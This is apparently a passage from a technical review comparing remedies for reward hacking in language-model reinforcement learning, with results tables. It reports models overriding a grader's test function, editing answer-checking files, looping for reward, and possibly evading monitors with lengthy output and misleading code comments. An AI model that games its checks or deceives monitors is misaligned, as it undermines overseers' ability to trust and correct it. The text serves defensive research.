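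Some versions of GRPO for agents compare individual steps instead of whole attempts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a setup with four attempts of about 50 steps each, in which the algorithm pools up to 200 steps and scores each by its own reward. A gain at step 10 and the loss that cancels it at step 20 are then separate samples, so the algorithm never adds them together. The paper's potential also scored the model's own predictions, so the guarantee didn't apply, and the paper reports that dense prediction rewards made the agents collapse. When every attempt in a group failed, the shaping could become the main difference between attempts and dominate the update, as Prime Intellect's hidden word did.

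### A guarantee about the destination

Potential-based shaping protects the main reward from badly designed hints, but it doesn't improve the main reward. If the main reward counts supported facts, the best policy with shaping still pads its answers.

The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, and a training run may stop well short of that. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a reward for varied solutions and states that this reward does not change the best policy. The paper still warns that a model may over-exploit the added reward during training, so its method caps the reward and gives it only for correct answers.

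A poor potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora proved that, for a family of algorithms that store a value estimate for each action, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. If the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find its goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Most bonuses in language-model training don't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus for each step can add up and favour longer attempts, and that a one-time milestone bonus avoids this but can still change which attempt scores best. Clay and colleagues used one-time milestones, which is why a near miss could earn substantial credit.

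### Squeezing extreme scores

Another general remedy makes each increase in the score worth less than the last. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied models trained against a learned quality score. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score $r$ with

$$R = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

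where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response from the model before reinforcement learning. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

Raising a response's score from the reference's level to one point above it adds 0.231 to the reward. Going from three points above to four adds 0.029, and going from five to ten adds only 0.007. The incentive to raise the score is therefore strongest near the reference's level, where Fu and colleagues found the score safer to optimise, and weak at very high scores, where hacking is more common.

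They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardise with the running average and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
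| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Average the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping also limits extreme scores, but it failed completely. Its limits move with the running average, so the upper limit probably rises as scores rise. A fixed upper limit reduced hacking in a separate test, which suggests that the limit must not move.

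Ordinary training had a win rate of only 0.1%, which makes the remedies look better than they might elsewhere. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was very weak in these runs, at 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger one also reduced hacking. On another dataset, ordinary PPO collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B while PAR stayed stable, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without PAR. Two authors compared 200 pairs of responses and preferred the PAR model's about 70% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. They didn't check ordinary training in the same way.

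Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to keeping the critic stable. The critic is the second model that PPO trains to predict rewards, and very large rewards make it unstable. They also prove that rewards between −1 and 1 keep the variance of the return below $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so their experiments support the explanation much better than the theorem does.

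### Why a sigmoid does less under GRPO

PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO, perhaps because GRPO has no critic and because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With a reference count of 3, the sigmoid turns the counts 8, 8, 8 and 12 from the opening example into rewards of 0.9933 for the first three answers and 0.9999 for the fourth.

| Reward | Fourth answer's advantage | After division |
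|---|---|---|
| Plain count | +3 | +1.73 |
| Sigmoid of the count | +0.005 | +1.73 |
| Count capped at five | 0 | 0 |

Before rewards are divided by their group's standard deviation, the sigmoid almost removes the incentive to add four more items. Division restores it in full, because it magnifies any difference within a group, however small. A hard cap still works after division because the four rewards are exactly equal. A designer who wants a saturating reward for a count should therefore use a hard cap, or a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

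### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

In their survey, Wang and colleagues write the usual training objective, with its KL term, as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes each output than the starting model did. For a fixed reward, the policy that maximises this objective gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to

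$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, the starting model writes it 0.1% of the time, and the model never solves the problem honestly. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the hack's odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it makes up 96% of responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, its share rises only to 0.7%. But the penalty also slows honest learning, because a rare correct answer with the same reward would likewise rise only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

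Fu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward their model earned but increased how often the judge preferred its responses.

The penalty failed on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, in which a model can edit the file that checks its answer. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained on these puzzles with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the hack rate exceeded 96% each time. They argue that the penalty works token by token, so a hacked response can stay close to the starting model by reusing phrases that model already tends to produce.

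The small coefficients alone could explain the failure. If the starting model hacks 1% of the time, a policy that always hacks can have a divergence from it as low as $\ln 100$, or 4.6. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is then 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Damani and colleagues didn't test a coefficient large enough to offset that gain.

If the reward is unbounded, a KL penalty may not be enough even with a reasonable coefficient. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one broken output earns 10,000, and a model raises its probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. With a reward between 0 and 1, the same shift could add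 at most 0.001 to the average. A KL penalty therefore works better with a bounded reward than with an unbounded one.

### Stopping before the damage

Developers can also use an earlier checkpoint, from before the model started to hack, but it is difficult to know when that was. In Fu and colleagues' ordinary runs, the reward kept rising while response quality fell, so the reward curve didn't show when to stop. With PAR, the curve levelled off while quality was still high, so developers can use the plateau to decide which checkpoint to keep.

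PAR had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. It helped mainly by keeping the model good for longer, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less. A developer who can measure quality reliably might do almost as well by stopping an ordinary run at the right time.

Some runs have no good time to stop training, such as those in which Cheng and colleagues' models collapsed early. In Beigi and colleagues' main coding experiment, only someone with the complete test suite could have seen when the true score peaked. Stopping at the peak would have preserved the model's performance, but the model would have kept what it had already learned about the flawed tests.

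### Monitors that penalise or remove hacks

During training, a monitor checks each response for signs of hacking. The program can then lower the reward of a flagged response (a penalty) or leave the response out of the update (screening).

A benchmark of both methods used Qwen 3 4B and 992 LeetCode problems. The grader called a function named `run_tests`, which the model could replace by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but didn't explain the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. Without any remedy, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and by step 200 it hacked 79% of the test problems. In another 14% of responses, it solved the problem but also replaced the function.

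The researchers compared several monitors, with three runs for each setting:

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, based on the true tests | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Gave protection, but the model learned less | Two of three runs learned to hack |

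Penalties worked better than screening. Screening only withholds reinforcement from a hack, while a penalty makes the hack less likely. Under screening, even with the perfect monitor, the model kept replacing the function in responses that also solved the problem, and did so more and more often.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to a monitor's value. The probe was right only 80% of the time during training but prevented all hacking when used for penalties. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one run learned to hack. The probe may have picked up early signs of a hack, but the researchers didn't establish this. The judge was right only about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of hacks, which explains why it gave some protection. Its mistakes were mostly false alarms, which explains why it hurt learning.

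The failure of the 90% monitor comes down to arithmetic. A passing response earned 3 for correctness and 0.5 for its format, and a flagged one lost 3. A hack therefore averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. In general, if passing earns $R$, an honest failure earns $f$ and the monitor catches a share $d$ of hacks, hacking earns less than failing only when the penalty $P$ satisfies

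$$P > \frac{R - f}{d}$$

Here the penalty $P$ had to exceed 3.33. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.10, but it would also have taken more reward from every honest response that the monitor flagged by mistake. GRPO applies that reduction to every token in the response, including the good code.

Across the benchmark, monitor accuracy correlated positively with the trained model's programming performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced performance by 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

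The averages hide large differences between runs. In most runs, the final hack rate was either zero or between 40% and 60%. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended above 20%. A developer who tried a remedy only once could easily misjudge it.

The model may also have learned to evade its monitors. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many more mistakes. In another run, the model added misleading comments to its code. With so few runs, these changes could be coincidences, but one would expect them if the monitor's approval is part of the reward.

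### Permission to hack

In inoculation prompting, developers use the training prompt to tell the model that the hack is acceptable or even wanted, rather than warning against it. They hope the model will connect hacking with this instruction and behave normally when they remove it.

The same benchmark tested several such prompts. Hack rates were low after some runs, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, which requires developers to know about it already. That prompt also lowered programming performance the most.

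Anthropic has reported that inoculation stopped reward hacking from spreading into wider misconduct in one of its training runs. This is a different aim from reducing the hacking itself, since a model in that setting can still hack without becoming generally dishonest. Prime Intellect tested giving a model permission to optimise for scoring patterns, but measured hacking only while the permission was in place, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would hack once it was removed.

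### Rewarding answers that look like good examples

A developer who can't describe every hack may still have examples of good work. Damani and colleagues use these in VARL, which trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the examples from the policy's outputs. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the check}] \times D$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is one of the examples. An output earns nothing unless it passes, and little if it doesn't resemble the examples. Because the discriminator keeps training, it can react when the policy adopts a new trick.

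On the arithmetic puzzles, VARL raised the true success rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a model trained on the true reward. VARL's hack rate was 1%. Hacking began to spread around step 30, then fell to almost zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples for this test, and 10% of them contained hacks. In theory, the best discriminator gives an output type the value

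$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

where $\rho$ is its share among the examples and $\pi$ its share among the policy's passing outputs. If 90% of those outputs are hacks, a hack gets 0.1 and an honest answer 0.9. If hacks fall to 10%, both get 0.5 and the discriminator no longer favours honesty. The formula therefore doesn't explain why hacking fell as low as 1%. Perhaps the hacks in the examples looked different from the policy's own, but Damani and colleagues don't test this.

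Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them let a hack earn credit for passing the check even after the discriminator had recognised it, and results on the puzzles were much worse. On a separate program-repair task, where the two rewards conflicted less, adding them worked about as well as multiplying them.

The program-repair task shows how VARL might discourage padding. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tended to rewrite whole programs. With stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied mostly on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues got better results by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot and style, so designers still have to choose which features it compares.

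They caution that VARL won't always prevent hacking and that it depends on demonstrations of good behaviour. Training two models against each other can also be unstable. They didn't test the method on a plain count, where multiplying the count by $D$ might not be enough. If padding triples the count and only halves $D$, the reward still rises by 50%.

### When exploration doesn't help

Several common adjustments leave the reward unchanged and are meant to help the model find better behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested them on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles published in 2017. Each puzzle has an observed reward used for training, and some also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

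In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Like the bicycle, it can earn the reward repeatedly, in this case by stepping onto an arrow, stepping back and repeating. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all learned this loop under GRPO. For the two largest, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden score, which is close to 50 for a near-perfect lap policy, ended near 0.

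Çağatan and Zhao tried these changes, though not every one on every puzzle:

- Giving separate credit to each step made no difference on the two puzzles where they tested it.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed an unsafe shortcut in another puzzle but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two had no effect on that shortcut.
- A bonus for varied outputs changed little at a weight of 0.01, and at 0.1 the model's text became incoherent.

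All the runs also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which didn't prevent the hacking, but none used a stronger penalty.

The paper attributes the failures to exploration, since the models settled on a shortcut before they found the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, the reward seems to be a bigger problem. Before any training on the puzzle, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove nearly perfect laps and earned an observed reward of 24, only about 2 more than the loop. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible observed reward at about 50, but no model came near that. If 24 is close to the real maximum, training would barely have favoured laps over the loop, even if a model had discovered them.

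Potential-based shaping wouldn't be enough here either, and the main reward would still have to be given directly for completing laps. Shaping would prevent a position bonus from rewarding the back-and-forth loop, but a full lap also returns the boat to where it started, so it would earn no shaping reward unless the state recorded completed laps.

| Remedy | Reward it helps most | Strongest evidence | Known failure |
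|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Bonuses for progress added to a sound main reward | Proof that the best policy stays the same | Preserves a flawed main reward, and has no effect in ordinary GRPO |
| Bounded transformation | Unbounded scores and counts | 70.8% win rate against 0.1% without it, in Fu and colleagues | Dividing advantages can undo it, and it does little for the best checkpoint |
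| KL penalty | Any, especially bounded rewards | Better responses when $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 0.1, in Fu and colleagues | Over 96% hacking at low strengths, in Damani and colleagues |
| Early stopping | Rewards that first improve the work and then harm it | Reward plateau came while quality was high, in Fu and colleagues | Needs a trusted measure of quality, or a reward that levels off in time |
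| Monitor with penalties | Tests and other pass marks with recognisable hacks | About 0% hacking against 79%, with a perfect monitor | Missed hacks can still pay, and false alarms hurt learning |
| Monitor with screening | The same | 0.9% hacking with a perfect monitor | Two of three runs hacked with a weak judge |
| Inoculation prompting | Pass marks with a known loophole | Low hack rates in some runs | Almost complete hacking in others |
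| VARL | Pass marks, when good examples exist | 1% hacking and 60% true success, in Damani and colleagues | Unstable training, and dependence on the examples and chosen features |
| More exploration or finer credit | Rewards that clearly favour the intended behaviour | None against hacking in Çağatan and Zhao | Models still settled on the shortcut |
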